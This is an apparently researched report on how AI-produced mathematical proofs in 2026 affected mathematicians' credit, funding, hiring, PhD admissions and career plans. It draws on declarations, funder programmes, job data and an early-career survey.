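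Lean's kernel doesn't check for missing citations, so someone who knows the literature has to check credit separately from correctness. The committee wanted to hold results back for a short, fixed period so they could appear with an assessment of credit. Other scientists objected to the committee withholding the proof materials. Douglas and colleagues accepted that a group should not both set a delay policy and apply it, and released everything they still had, marked as unassessed. Readers may now see a proof before anyone has checked whom it should credit.

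### The declarations

Mathematicians had begun to organise before either dispute. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June, grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025. A working group of 16 wrote it, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. It has the most detailed demands of the collective statements:

- Authors should disclose the tools they use, take responsibility for correctness and make an active effort to find and credit the sources of a result.
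- Only people should receive credit, not automated systems.
- Results should appear in peer-reviewed publications, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement.
- Companies should not train AI on authors' work without consent.
- Funders and professional organisations should support public research laboratories that are independent of industry.

The Leiden Declaration had 4,487 signatures at the latest count (*Signatories*). Its rule on human credit is clear enough, though Weinreich complains that the text leaves signatories "generous room for interpretation". OpenAI did not follow that rule on its title page in September.

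Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Yu Deng, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argue that solving famous problems was only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies are using it in a way that undermines understanding. They say rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. The declaration calls for urgent action by mathematicians, companies and society but makes no specific demands. Tao regretted that there had been no time for wider consultation. Over 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, and about 8,000 by later that month.

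Proofs and Prompts published replies from two critics in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that formally verified machine proofs give mathematicians more to build on. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but objects that universities spent decades rewarding output. He writes that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing it. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to push institutions to change how they reward people.

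Doğan's criticism is the more damaging because many of the signatories can influence hiring in their own departments, whereas OpenAI has little reason to care what signatories say in a declaration about its goals.

According to DeepTech, the German Mathematical Society's leadership used its statement of 13 November to reject the idea that mathematicians should only verify what machines produce, and to call on the whole community to create new conditions for early-career researchers, who face the most pressure from evaluation.

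Weinreich goes furthest and calls for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics. Besides reserved posts, the proposals include a committee on AI in every department and grants, prizes and conferences for mathematics done without it. About 150 mathematicians wrote to Weinreich after reading an early version. This led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which launched on 9 September and had about 700 members later that month. Etingof and Gerovitch respect people who refuse to use AI but see "no button to opt out" for the profession. The signalling example supports this view, because a person who gives up AI still competes with people who use it. Reserved posts would protect such a person, but only if departments agreed to create them.

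### Keeping ideas secret

Before the eighteenth century, mathematicians often protected their results by hiding them. Gamburd recalls that Tartaglia revealed his solution of the cubic equation to Cardano only under an oath of secrecy, and that Newton sent Leibniz a description of his calculus as an anagram. Journals rewarded openness by giving priority to whoever published a result first. Gamburd fears that mathematicians will now hide their results again because AI companies can use whatever they publish.

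DeepTech describes comments from three MIT students' survey of graduate students and postdocs. Some respondents had already become reluctant to discuss current projects at conferences or to list future directions at the end of a paper. One group had shown a visitor a problem it had been working on for months, and everyone had agreed to solve it without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the head of the group a complete AI-generated proof.

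These accounts come from people who chose to answer a survey, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. But the fear is reasonable, because a colleague who overhears a good question may now be able to answer it with AI the same day.

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, proposes an academic consortium that would run its own powerful AI tools, with enforceable guarantees to protect unpublished ideas. Buckmaster could have drafted his papers there without wondering whether a competitor's model was being trained on them. The consortium would not have stopped the visitor, who needed to know only the question.

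Secrecy also makes it harder to prove where an idea came from. The Yang–Mills–Higgs paper followed talks given months earlier, which could serve as evidence. Someone who tells nobody about a project is less likely to be overtaken, but has no witnesses if a committee later asks whether AI had the idea.

### Rules that have changed

Publishers have changed more than employers have. arXiv's two-paper limit restricts how much people can submit but doesn't change how they get credit. Mordecki (2026), in *Hostages*, reports that some journals have temporarily stopped accepting papers because of a large increase in submissions, driven mainly by AI, and cites a notice from *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*. In September the Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau announced plans for a journal devoted to AI-assisted mathematics, with himself as editor-in-chief.

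No major prize appears to have rewritten its rules. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize for Navier–Stokes, so the Clay Mathematics Institute has not had to decide whether a company can win it for a proof its model produced.

DeepTech reports that most departments have no clear rules on how much AI mathematicians may use in a paper or how hiring committees should judge the result. By early December there was no public sign that any department had replaced publication lists with the kind of interviews Etingof and Gerovitch recommend, or reserved a post for someone who avoids AI. People applying for jobs that autumn did not know how committees would weigh papers that AI had helped them write.

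## Who pays mathematicians

Universities pay most mathematicians, largely because they need people to teach. They can choose whom to hire on the strength of a new theorem, but whether a post exists seldom depends on one. As a result, easily produced AI proofs disrupted hiring in 2026 before they threatened the funding for these jobs. Funding for research alone is more vulnerable, and many postdocs depend on it.

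### Teaching, grants and endowments

A mathematics professor at an American research university usually has a nine-month contract that covers both teaching and research. The university pays the salary from tuition fees, state funding, gifts and other income. Much of the teaching is for engineering, economics and science students who need calculus or statistics. Demand for it depends on how many of these students enrol, not on the faculty's recent research.

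The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of pure mathematics, can add to that salary. It normally pays a professor for no more than two months a year across all its grants. Someone who earns $117,000 for nine months, or $13,000 a month, could get another $26,000, which is 18% of the new total. A tenured professor who loses the grant keeps the job and the other 82%, while a postdoc paid entirely from the same grant loses the job.

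France separates research from teaching more sharply. University lecturers must teach 192 hours a year, while researchers at the CNRS, the national research organisation, have no teaching duties. The state employs both as civil servants. New CNRS posts therefore depend on the state's willingness to pay for research itself, although existing researchers have permanent jobs.

British universities receive a block research grant that depends partly on the quality of their staff's research. In the last national assessment, in 2021, publications and other research outputs made up 60% of the score. A British mathematics department can lose money if assessors rate its papers lower, so its income depends more directly on the theorems it publishes than the income of most American departments does.

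Many universities also have endowments, invested funds whose yearly income supports a purpose the donor chose. If a $5 million fund pays out 4.5% a year, it will support a post costing $225,000 a year indefinitely.

| Source of money | What it mainly pays for | How far it depends on new theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching income | Permanent salaries; PhD students who teach | Little, though theorems help decide who gets the post |
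| British block grants | University research in general | Strongly, because assessors grade publications |
| Project grants | Postdocs, research time, travel | Strongly, because panels judge past results and plans for new ones |
| Endowments | Named professorships and fellowships | Little, once the donor has given the money |
| Philanthropy | Fellowships, institutes, events, software | Varies from scheme to scheme |
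| AI companies | Staff, problem writing, grading | Little, because companies mainly want better models and evidence of what they can do |

Collas complains that funders behave "as if theorems were the product", with teaching as the justification, and that nobody has worked out how to pay for understanding. People who lobby for mathematics often point to its economic benefits instead. Collas cites a study that credits the mathematical sciences with 4.2 million British jobs in 2023, or 13% of employment. But such studies count all economic activity that uses mathematics, and much of that mathematics is centuries old, so they are weak evidence for the value of new theorems.

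### Public funders in 2025 and 2026

The best-known American cuts of 2025 had political or budgetary causes. In April and May the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants across the sciences, many of them connected with diversity programmes. At the end of July it suspended about 300 more at the University of California, Los Angeles, worth $108 million, after the Trump administration accused the university of tolerating antisemitism. The suspensions included grants to Terence Tao and to the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, where he is director of special projects. In August a federal judge ordered the NSF to restore the suspended grants.

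The White House also asked Congress to cut the NSF's 2026 budget by 57%, to $3.9 billion. The request largely spared research on AI and quantum technology, so it would have shifted the agency towards AI, but nobody presented it as a way to replace mathematicians with software. Congress refused and in January 2026 gave the NSF $8.75 billion, about 3% less than before. A separate 2025 law raised the tax on the investment income of the richest universities from 1.4% to as much as 8%, which leaves them less money for endowed posts.

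No funder cited AI's ability to prove theorems as a reason for these cuts, which came before the major results of 2026. Because public budgets change slowly, a funder that reconsidered its support for mathematics after the Navier–Stokes announcement in September would mostly be deciding about money for 2027 or later.

Some public funders have responded to AI by increasing funding for certain kinds of mathematics. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme called expMath that aims to speed up progress in pure mathematics. Collas says its projects range from number theory to differential equations. In August 2025 the NSF announced more than $74 million for six mathematics institutes, including a new one for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, directed by Jeremy Avigad.

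*Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?* (Hofer, 2026) quotes notes from a meeting where David Spergel, president of the Simons Foundation, discussed the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's AI-for-science programme. According to the notes, Japan joined "on condition that AI for math be included as a priority area". Hofer, an emeritus professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, considers it significant that somebody had to insist on including mathematics.

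Plans announced in Europe in 2025 would increase research spending. The European Commission proposed €175 billion for the EU's research programme from 2028 to 2034, nearly twice the current amount, and the British government set aside £86 billion for research over four years. Neither plan reserved money for pure mathematics, so a geometer who doesn't use AI could lose funding even while total research spending grows.

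### The Simons programme

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a New York charity that has supported mathematics for decades, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians cope with the rapid rise of AI in their field.

Mathematicians had asked for something like it two weeks earlier. OpenAI had approached several of them about an advisory board, and they set up an independent body instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil and Melanie Matchett Wood. More than 600 people answered the group's request for advice. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says the members would prefer companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that nobody else can use. If a company does release results that no person understands, the members want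 the company to help pay for the work of understanding them, and they want existing nonprofit institutions to decide who gets the money.

They also want companies to do more of the work themselves. Before a release, a company should search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas and have a model rewrite each proof as an ordinary paper. Mathematicians would then have less to clean up, whoever paid them.

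The three partners contribute in different ways:

- **OpenAI** gives $5 million. 凤凰网 reports that its models and computing power come on top of this sum.
- **Anthropic** gives $5 million, in a mixture of money, computing power and access to Claude.
- **The Simons Foundation** would supply the remaining $5 million if the three shares add up to the total. EconoTimes notes that the announcements gave no separate figure for the foundation.

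The foundation chooses among proposals from researchers. The money supports workshops, conferences and other activities at which mathematicians check AI's results, learn to use the tools and discuss standards for reviewing AI-assisted work. *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that it also supports special research programmes. Scientists in other basic subjects may also get access to the companies' tools, so mathematicians may not receive all the benefits.

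Mathematics institutes had until 1 December to apply for the Simons Foundation's *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026). The foundation also has older schemes that fund people more directly. Simons Investigators get long-term support to study fundamental questions, and dissertation fellowships support PhD students in their final years.

Other donors pay for software, so someone who is good at building tools can win a grant without proving a theorem. XTX Markets, a trading firm, is the founding donor of the AI for Math Fund, which gives open-source projects up to $1 million over two years. Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* describes one such project, which links Lean to Macaulay2, a program for algebraic calculations. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* also lists grants of up to $100,000 for prototypes, datasets, tools and events.

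### What $15 million buys

If a postdoc costs $125,000 a year, including health insurance, pension and the university's overheads, $15 million in cash would pay for 60 two-year postdocs. The real number would be lower, because part of Anthropic's share is computing and model access. If OpenAI's $5 million were the only cash, it would pay for 20. A $15 million endowment paying out 4.5% a year would support only five postdocs at a time, but permanently.

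The programme pays mainly for events, which are much cheaper. If a week-long workshop costs $2,000 for each of 30 people, $15 million would pay for 250 workshops. Participants would spend a total of 7,500 weeks at them, or about 167 working years. The cost per week is low because the programme would cover travel and lodging while universities kept paying their salaries. At the postdoc's rate, the participants' time would be worth about $21 million, more than the whole programme costs.

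The programme's $15 million is far more than checking would cost. Refereeing the October papers that lack formal proofs would take about 8,400 hours on the earlier estimate, which at the same rate would cost less than $600,000. But the programme also has to pay for understanding the papers, which takes much longer. The $15 million is small compared with the roughly $250 million that the NSF's mathematics division spends each year.

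Spergel defends the programme with the familiar argument that mathematics is more than a collection of theorems, and says the mathematical community has to lead the discussions. The foundation chooses the recipients, which follows AGMAI's advice and gives the companies less control than they would have over their own grants.

Critics object that the companies decide which results to release and then pay mathematicians to deal with them. The Association for Human Mathematics says in Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The association had already described the October release as a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to 凤凰网. Andrew Sutherland, who later documented the checks on the Riemann proof, praised OpenAI for correcting its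 errors quickly but thought it needed to do more to regain trust.

Collas had argued in August that a company can take responsibility for a proof's correctness cheaply, because machines do the checking. Researchers do the expensive work of digesting the proof, and the company doesn't pay them. Economists call such a cost an externality. The usual remedy is to make whoever causes the cost pay for it, so the Simons programme partly answers the complaint, but it is voluntary and the donors chose its size.

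Whether it is fair to charge that the programme pays people to process the companies' output will depend on which proposals win. The programme's stated aims allow both a seminar that spends a term on one of OpenAI's manuscripts, which would fit the charge, and a summer school that teaches number theorists to use Claude on their own questions, which would not.

### Free access to models

AI companies give away access to their models on a much larger scale than they give cash. In July, OpenAI promised 100,000 academics free access in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). Within two weeks it had received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people, and it held a lottery for the first 10,000 places.

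In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the target to 200,000 and announced 50,000 new first-come, first-served grants. Each grant gives ChatGPT Plus to one researcher and up to two collaborators. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on their data, which should matter to anyone who worries about what happens to unpublished drafts, as Tristan Buckmaster did.

Anthropic made a similar offer in August, opening 10,000 places for a year, free at the standard level and $15 a month for five times the usage (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). It also began offering free computing credits for projects outside biology, including ones as demanding as Claude's work on the zeta function.

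These offers cover scientists in every subject, so mathematicians will get only a small share of the places. They also don't put academics on equal terms with the companies. ChatGPT Plus normally costs $20 a month, and the model behind the October manuscripts was not for sale. A Plus subscription is still useful for finding a lemma or checking a calculation.

Another limitation of free access is that the company can end it. Anthropic's places last a year. A research group that has reorganised its work around Claude by then will have to pay for access or change how it works again.

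### Paid work for AI companies

Some mathematicians have left universities for AI companies. Ernest Ryu went to OpenAI, Levent Alpöge works at Anthropic, and Ken Ono joined the start-up Axiom Math. Investors put $64 million into Axiom in a 2025 funding round, more than four times the value of the Simons programme.

Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ono gave a talk at Berkeley to about 150 students, postdocs and professors. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that he warned them they might be entering a profession that no longer existed. "You need to brace," he said. The audience was angry and asked questions during every slide.

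Few universities can match what AI companies pay. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic advertised research jobs with base salaries of $300,000 or more, roughly three times what a new assistant professor of mathematics earns in the United States. AI companies rarely publish how many mathematicians they employ, so it is hard to judge how many mathematicians universities are losing to them.

Some of these jobs involve working for AI in the sense used here. OpenAI's staff, for example, helped prepare the manuscripts for its ten August results. Collas complains that the company's account of the discovery names none of these people, so a reader with a question has nobody to write to. The staff are paid for this work but get no public credit that they could show another employer.

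Other mathematicians keep their university posts and do paid work for AI companies on the side. They write hard problems for testing models and worked solutions for training them, and they grade the models' answers. Collas reports that models trained on published papers and online forums did worse than the companies had hoped. The companies then commissioned new material from mathematicians.

The research group Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI funded. In May 2025, Epoch AI brought about 30 of them to Berkeley, with Ono among the judges, and offered $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark covering many subjects, had a $500,000 prize fund that paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

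Writing problems for AI models is an unstable way to earn a living. A problem earns a reward only if current models fail on it, and each new model makes such problems harder to write. As the models improve, buyers need fewer but better experts, unless they start paying for other work, such as judging whether a long proof is well explained.

Grading usually pays by the hour. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and assess answers for AI developers, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. That average includes doctors, lawyers and others, so a mathematician's rate may be quite different. At $85 an hour, 1,800 hours would come to $153,000, more than the assumed full cost of a postdoc. But contractors have to pay for their own health insurance and pension, may have no work next month, and cannot put confidential grading on a publication list.

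Much of the expert help is still unpaid. AGMAI's members accept no money for advising AI companies, which protects their independence. Volunteers improved OpenAI's October papers. In both cases, people with university posts could afford to help because they already had salaries. A postdoc with six months left on a contract is much less able to work unpaid.

Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry in October. Its *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends joint appointments, flexible leave and internships to make moving between sectors easier. A mathematician could then spend two years at Anthropic without giving up a permanent post. These arrangements would also give companies more influence in departments, which may be why the participants insist that mathematicians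 should guide any partnership with industry.

### Computing instead of postdocs

A university administrator might decide that computing now produces more mathematics per dollar than people do. Vasiliy Neckrasov's AI agent costs $200 a month, so the $125,000 that funds one postdoc for a year would buy 52 year-long subscriptions, enough for a fair-sized department. Collas puts the cost of OpenAI's ten August results at about $2,000 each, so the same money would buy 62 results. But he notes that this figure excludes the failed attempts and the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a model.

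Hofer fears that government agencies and other institutions will reason in a similar way. If their leaders think that "AI will do the mathematics for us", they may see no point in letting mathematicians help set the direction of research. Hofer thinks it hardly matters whether the leaders are right, because they will act on what they believe. He presents this as speculation, based partly on his experience with engineers, many of whom thought they already knew all the mathematics they needed.

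The University of Leicester in Britain has already cut mathematicians in favour of AI. In 2021 it proposed to end research in pure mathematics, keep some teaching-only posts, and invest in AI, computational modelling and data science. AI could not yet prove research-level theorems, so Leicester was choosing one field over another rather than replacing people with software. An administrator today could make a stronger argument for the same choice.

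Etingof and Gerovitch expect teaching to protect many posts. Students have had excellent online texts and lectures for years, and more recently AI tutors, but they still go to universities. They attribute this partly to the social nature of learning and partly to the inertia of educational institutions. They also note that mathematics PhDs who leave academia have usually found good jobs, which gives universities a reason to keep training PhD students.

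This is a good argument for the survival of mathematics departments but a weaker one for research, because a university can keep the lectures and take away the time to do anything else, which is roughly what Leicester planned. Employment figures would not show the loss of research time, since a professor who teaches twice as many courses is still counted as a mathematician.

Etingof and Gerovitch also reply that donors gave many endowments specifically for academic mathematics, and universities generally cannot use them for anything else. How well this protects mathematicians depends on the wording of each gift. A fund for a named professorship has to support a professor, but a fund for "mathematics" might also cover computing if a dean could show that mathematicians used it. Most endowed professorships go to senior people at wealthy universities, so they do little for a postdoc whose salary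 comes from a three-year grant.

The arithmetic also gives administrators less reason to cut posts than it first appears to. If one postdoc's salary pays for everybody's subscriptions, the department doesn't need to give up a second post. A $5 million computing project, by contrast, would cost as much as 40 postdoc-years, and few departments have that many postdocs to give up. A consortium or a national laboratory could make that trade much more easily, which is one reason mathematicians want a say in how such bodies spend their money.

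If a department did make the exchange, it would probably cut postdoc posts first. When a postdoc's contract ended, the department could decide not to advertise the post again, without having to dismiss a professor, break the terms of an endowment or cancel a course.

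## PhD places, postdocs and the decision to stay

PhD students and postdocs would be the first to lose places if universities spent less on mathematics, and some may leave before that happens. In a survey from September and October 2026, about 70% of the early-career mathematicians who answered said they had recently become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Some American universities were also cutting PhD places, but mainly because they were short of money. Nobody yet knows how many people will leave because of AI, since many were already leaving mathematics long before AI could prove new theorems.

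### PhDs and jobs before 2026

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the NSF, surveys people as they finish research PhDs in the United States. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* counts 2,004 recipients in mathematics and statistics in the academic year 2023–24. Of these, 921 were in mathematics itself, 641 in statistics and 442 in applied mathematics. According to NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, statistical profiles*, the median mathematics student took 5.8 years to finish, and 39% held temporary visas.

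Of the 921 mathematicians, 811 reported their plans. The percentages below come from NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*.

| Plan at graduation | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc arranged | 40.7% | 330 |
| Other job arranged | 27.4% | 222 |
| Still looking for work or further study | 29.6% | 240 |
| Something else | 2.2% | 18 |

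About 137 of the 222 graduates with jobs were staying in academia, but only about 43 of them, or 5% of the 811 graduates, had tenure-track posts. Nearly a third of the graduates had nothing arranged, though some of them probably found work soon afterwards.

The job market was already weakening. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* shows that the share of new PhDs in mathematics and statistics with a definite job or postdoc fell by 6 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. Among those who took a job in the United States other than a postdoc, the share staying in academia fell from 73% in 2004 to 39% in 2024, though the 2024 figure was 12 points higher than in 2023.

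American departments were trying to fill 794 tenure-track and 884 non-tenure-track posts in mathematics in 2018–19, according to the American Mathematical Society's *Mathematical and Statistical Sciences Annual Survey* (Jahan, Barr and colleagues, 2022). The number of tenure-track openings had stayed between 791 and 849 for five years. New PhDs, of whom there are 921 a year, compete for tenure-track posts with postdocs from earlier years, professors who want to move and applicants from abroad.

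These figures leave out students who never finish. There doesn't seem to be a recent national dropout rate for mathematics PhDs. The Council of Graduate Schools' PhD Completion Project found that about 55% of students who began doctorates in mathematics and the physical sciences in the early 1990s finished within ten years. A department that lost a third of its PhD students after 2026 would need to compare that loss with its own past dropout rate before blaming AI.

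### Admissions and hiring for 2026–27

No national count of mathematics PhD admissions or job openings for 2026–27 seems to be public yet, and the government figures will come too late to help. NCSES scheduled its next release for 25 September 2026. If the agency follows its usual pattern, that release will cover people who finished their PhDs by mid-2025, and figures for those who finish in 2026–27 will appear in autumn 2028.

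Some earlier figures cover all subjects together. The Association of American Universities found that 55 research universities admitted 15% fewer PhD students for autumn 2026 than a year earlier, according to 封面新闻's Chinese news report *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026). LaChance (2026) reports in *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications* that applications from American students rose by 3% while those from international students fell by 21%. If 39% of mathematics applicants were international, the same share as among graduates, and both groups followed these trends, applications in mathematics would have fallen by about 6%.

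AI's mathematical results can explain very little of this. American PhD programmes usually set their deadlines in December or January, so most people who started in autumn 2026 had applied before the first round of *First Proof* in February.

Universities mostly give financial reasons for admitting fewer students. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Graduate School will limit enrollment* attributes Yale's limit to tighter budgets. Chu reports in MIT's student newspaper that federal funding cuts since the beginning of 2025 have led MIT and other universities to shrink many graduate programmes. Funding cuts can also reduce applications. One mechanical engineering student who had seriously considered a PhD decided not to apply, largely because of the cuts.

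George Washington University paused admissions to five PhD programmes for 2026–27, including mathematics, so it could afford to keep its promises to current students. Its mathematics department has announced that it will offer fully funded places again for autumn 2027.

Dartmouth College's decision is more closely connected to AI, though the link is still uncertain. Its mathematics department usually admits seven to nine PhD students a year. In November the college cancelled admissions for 2027–28, about a month after OpenAI released hundreds of results and a few weeks before the 15 December application deadline. It will not read the applications already received. The department's professors learned of the decision on 6 November, and its chair has told students he doesn't expect the college to reverse it. Current students keep their funding.

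Dartmouth's official reason is that it is reviewing the department. *It Is a Small Math Program* (D’Agostino, 2026) adds that the college is trying to cut $50 million from its spending. An unnamed professor in the department told a Chinese newspaper that the main causes were weaker federal support for theoretical research and a change in the college's priorities, which now include AI and its uses in other subjects. The professor also thinks AI is undermining training in which students learn by finding and proving results themselves. This is one person's interpretation, and the college has not said that AI influenced the decision.

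The same professor estimates that each PhD costs Dartmouth at least $500,000 over five years. A group of eight would cost at least $4 million, so an administrator looking for savings would have a reason to pause admissions even if AI could not prove theorems. The pause also has little effect nationally, because eight students are fewer than 1% of those who earn mathematics PhDs in the United States each year.

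Universities were still advertising jobs that autumn. The National Association of Mathematicians listed an assistant professorship at Boston University for July 2027, with an expected salary of $120,000 to $140,000, subject to final approval (NAM's *Job announcements* (2026)). JBHE's *Mathematics Jobs* included a tenure-track post and two-year fellowships at the University of California, Los Angeles. These few advertisements cannot show whether there were fewer posts than in 2025.

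### The early-career survey

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three mathematicians at MIT, thought that Fields medallists and others with secure jobs had dominated the debate about AI. They surveyed graduate students in their own department, then wrote a longer questionnaire for PhD students and postdocs elsewhere. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026) reports the answers of 268 people from nearly 60 institutions. About 85% were PhD students and the rest were postdocs. Most were in the United States and worked mainly in pure mathematics.

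The form was open from 17 September to 8 October. It spread through departmental mailing lists, word of mouth and group chats at conferences.

Of the 266 people who answered one survey question on whether the probability of continuing in academic mathematics had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months", 69.9% said it had fallen. The other percentages below come from Romero's (2026) account of the survey, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

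| Subject | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in academic mathematics | Less likely: 69.9% | More likely: 9% |
| Getting a tenure-track job | Harder: 76% | Easier: 7% |
| Motivation for research | Lower: 77% | Higher: 10% |
| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 55% | Enjoy it: 31% |

When asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on, 86 people said "very unhappy" and six said "very happy".

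Many respondents use AI despite disliking it. One would prefer never to use it in mathematics but feels pressure to keep up with people who do. A PhD student who avoids AI to learn how to solve problems sees other students using it and publishing more, and worries that hiring committees will prefer those students.

Of the 181 respondents who said how their AI subscriptions were paid for, 62% paid out of pocket, 23% got access through a department or university, 20% through a supervisor or research group, and 12% free from an AI company (some had more than one source). OpenAI and Anthropic had announced free access for academics during the summer, but it had evidently not reached most of these people. A $200 monthly subscription costs $2,400 a year, a large expense on a PhD student's stipend. One respondent feared "a big class struggle" between people who can afford the best models and people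 who can't.

### In their own words

The survey also asked for written comments. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random sample of about half of them, all from people who had agreed to be quoted.

Different professors had several times sent one respondent AI-generated proofs to check. The professors meant no offence, but the respondent found it insulting to go from being a collaborator to a "machine checker". Another respondent needed to understand a paper written entirely by AI to continue a project. The text was so unclear that the respondent could not work out the statement of the main theorem, and none of the paper's human authors could explain much of it. The project had been stuck for several weeks.

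Both people were working for AI in the sense used here. In the first case, senior mathematicians passed the checking to someone with less power to refuse. In the second, nobody assigned the work, but an AI's result took time that an early-career mathematician would otherwise have spent on their own question. These two accounts don't show how common either experience is.

The survey also raised the possibility that proof digestion might become mathematicians' main creative task. Some comments were hostile to the idea. One person objected to the word "digestion" as a term introduced by AI companies. Another suspected that people with tenure were leading the conversation because they wanted something to do once AI surpassed them at proving theorems, and doubted that anyone would pay for digestion on a large scale. A third thought a job consisting only of digestion would be unpleasant, and had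 seen no proposal for hiring people to do it that seemed trustworthy.

Other respondents welcomed the changes. One was relieved that new results might count for less, because this could end the pressure to publish constantly and lead departments to value teaching more. Another found AI at least as helpful as a supervisor. A third wrote of new mathematics: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." That person would lose little if AI took over finding proofs, as long as someone still paid people to learn mathematics.

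Some respondents were both more productive and more worried. One used AI to work on several projects at once and spent more time on the overall picture, but expected AI to get better at that too within a year. This person would count as a success in a productivity study but might still leave the profession.

### How much weight the 70% can bear

Respondents chose to take part, and anxious people may have been more willing to answer a questionnaire about AI. If those whose chances of staying had fallen were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 44% instead of 70%. That is still a large fraction of the profession's newest members, but nobody knows how strong the bias was, and it could have run the other way if the most discouraged people ignored the survey.

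The question also doesn't measure how far people's chances of staying fell. Someone who went from 95% to 90% gave the same answer as someone who went from 60% to 10%. If the average fall among the 70% was 10 percentage points, and nobody else's chances changed, about seven more people in every hundred would eventually leave. If it was 50 points, about 35 more would leave.

Even a careful estimate of whether one will stay is only a prediction. Students who expect to leave may change their minds if they get a good job offer, and others may want to stay but never get one. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn against treating its answers as the views of mathematicians in general.

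Nearly all respondents had answered the survey before 6 October, when OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six weeks after the survey closed. Respondents would probably have been more pessimistic in December, though some may have felt better once they saw how much explanation the new proofs needed.

There is little to compare these results with. On 24 October, Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol published a questionnaire that asks mathematicians open-ended questions, including how secure their own positions are. In *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) says it is meant to help people think and to start a structured discussion, not to produce statistics. The answers could show why a tenured professor and a postdoc see the same events differently, but not what share of each group plans to leave. Hagen understands that others are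 planning a statistical survey with social scientists.

### Three ways to lose mathematicians

The number of people training for mathematical careers could shrink because universities fund fewer places, fewer people apply, or more people leave after they start. Who would have to act depends on the cause, since universities and funders can restore places but can't make students want them.

If funding cuts were the cause, offers would fall while applications held steady. Dartmouth is a clear example, since it turned away people who had already applied. By December 2026, funding cuts were the best documented of the three causes, and the evidence pointed more to budgets than to AI.

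If students lost interest in mathematics PhDs, applications would fall, and eventually departments would be unable to fill their places. Applications for autumn 2027 are the first that the major results of 2026 could have influenced, and many deadlines had not yet passed in early December. International students may stay away because of visas or politics, so a fall in Americans' applications to mathematics but not to other sciences would be stronger evidence of an effect of AI. One respondent could not think of a good argument for telling a high-school student to study mathematics, but could not name a degree safer from AI either.

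The survey gives a reason to expect more students to abandon PhDs, fewer new graduates to take postdocs and more postdocs to leave early. One respondent, for example, was considering a move into AI safety, and another wondered whether to start studying something more applied. No published count yet shows that this has happened.

These three changes would affect the number of professors differently. *A Discrete–Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (Babasola, Adeyemi and colleagues, 2026) models the path from undergraduate study to faculty jobs. In the model, universities can hire only as many professors as there are vacancies, so when candidates outnumber vacancies, producing more PhDs mostly adds to the number of postdocs waiting for a permanent job.

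As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each year 400 people start postdocs, 200 postdocs become professors and 20% of postdocs leave academia. The number of postdocs settles at 1,000, because at that size 200 leave academia and 200 become professors each year, which balances the 400 arrivals.

| Change | Postdocs in the long run | Professors hired each year | Postdocs per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
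| None | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
| 10% fewer people start postdocs | 800 | 200 | 4 |
| 30% of postdocs leave each year | 667 | 200 | 3.3 |
| Universities cut half the vacancies | 1,500 | 100 | 15 |

Fewer PhD places or more departures would shorten the queue without reducing the number of professors, as long as enough candidates remained to fill the vacancies. Cutting permanent posts would reduce the number of professors and make the queue much longer. Babasola and colleagues likewise find that the rate at which professors leave and the number universities can hire matter more in the long run than the number of degrees awarded. They took some of the model's parameters from published sources and assumed others, and do not present the model as a forecast.

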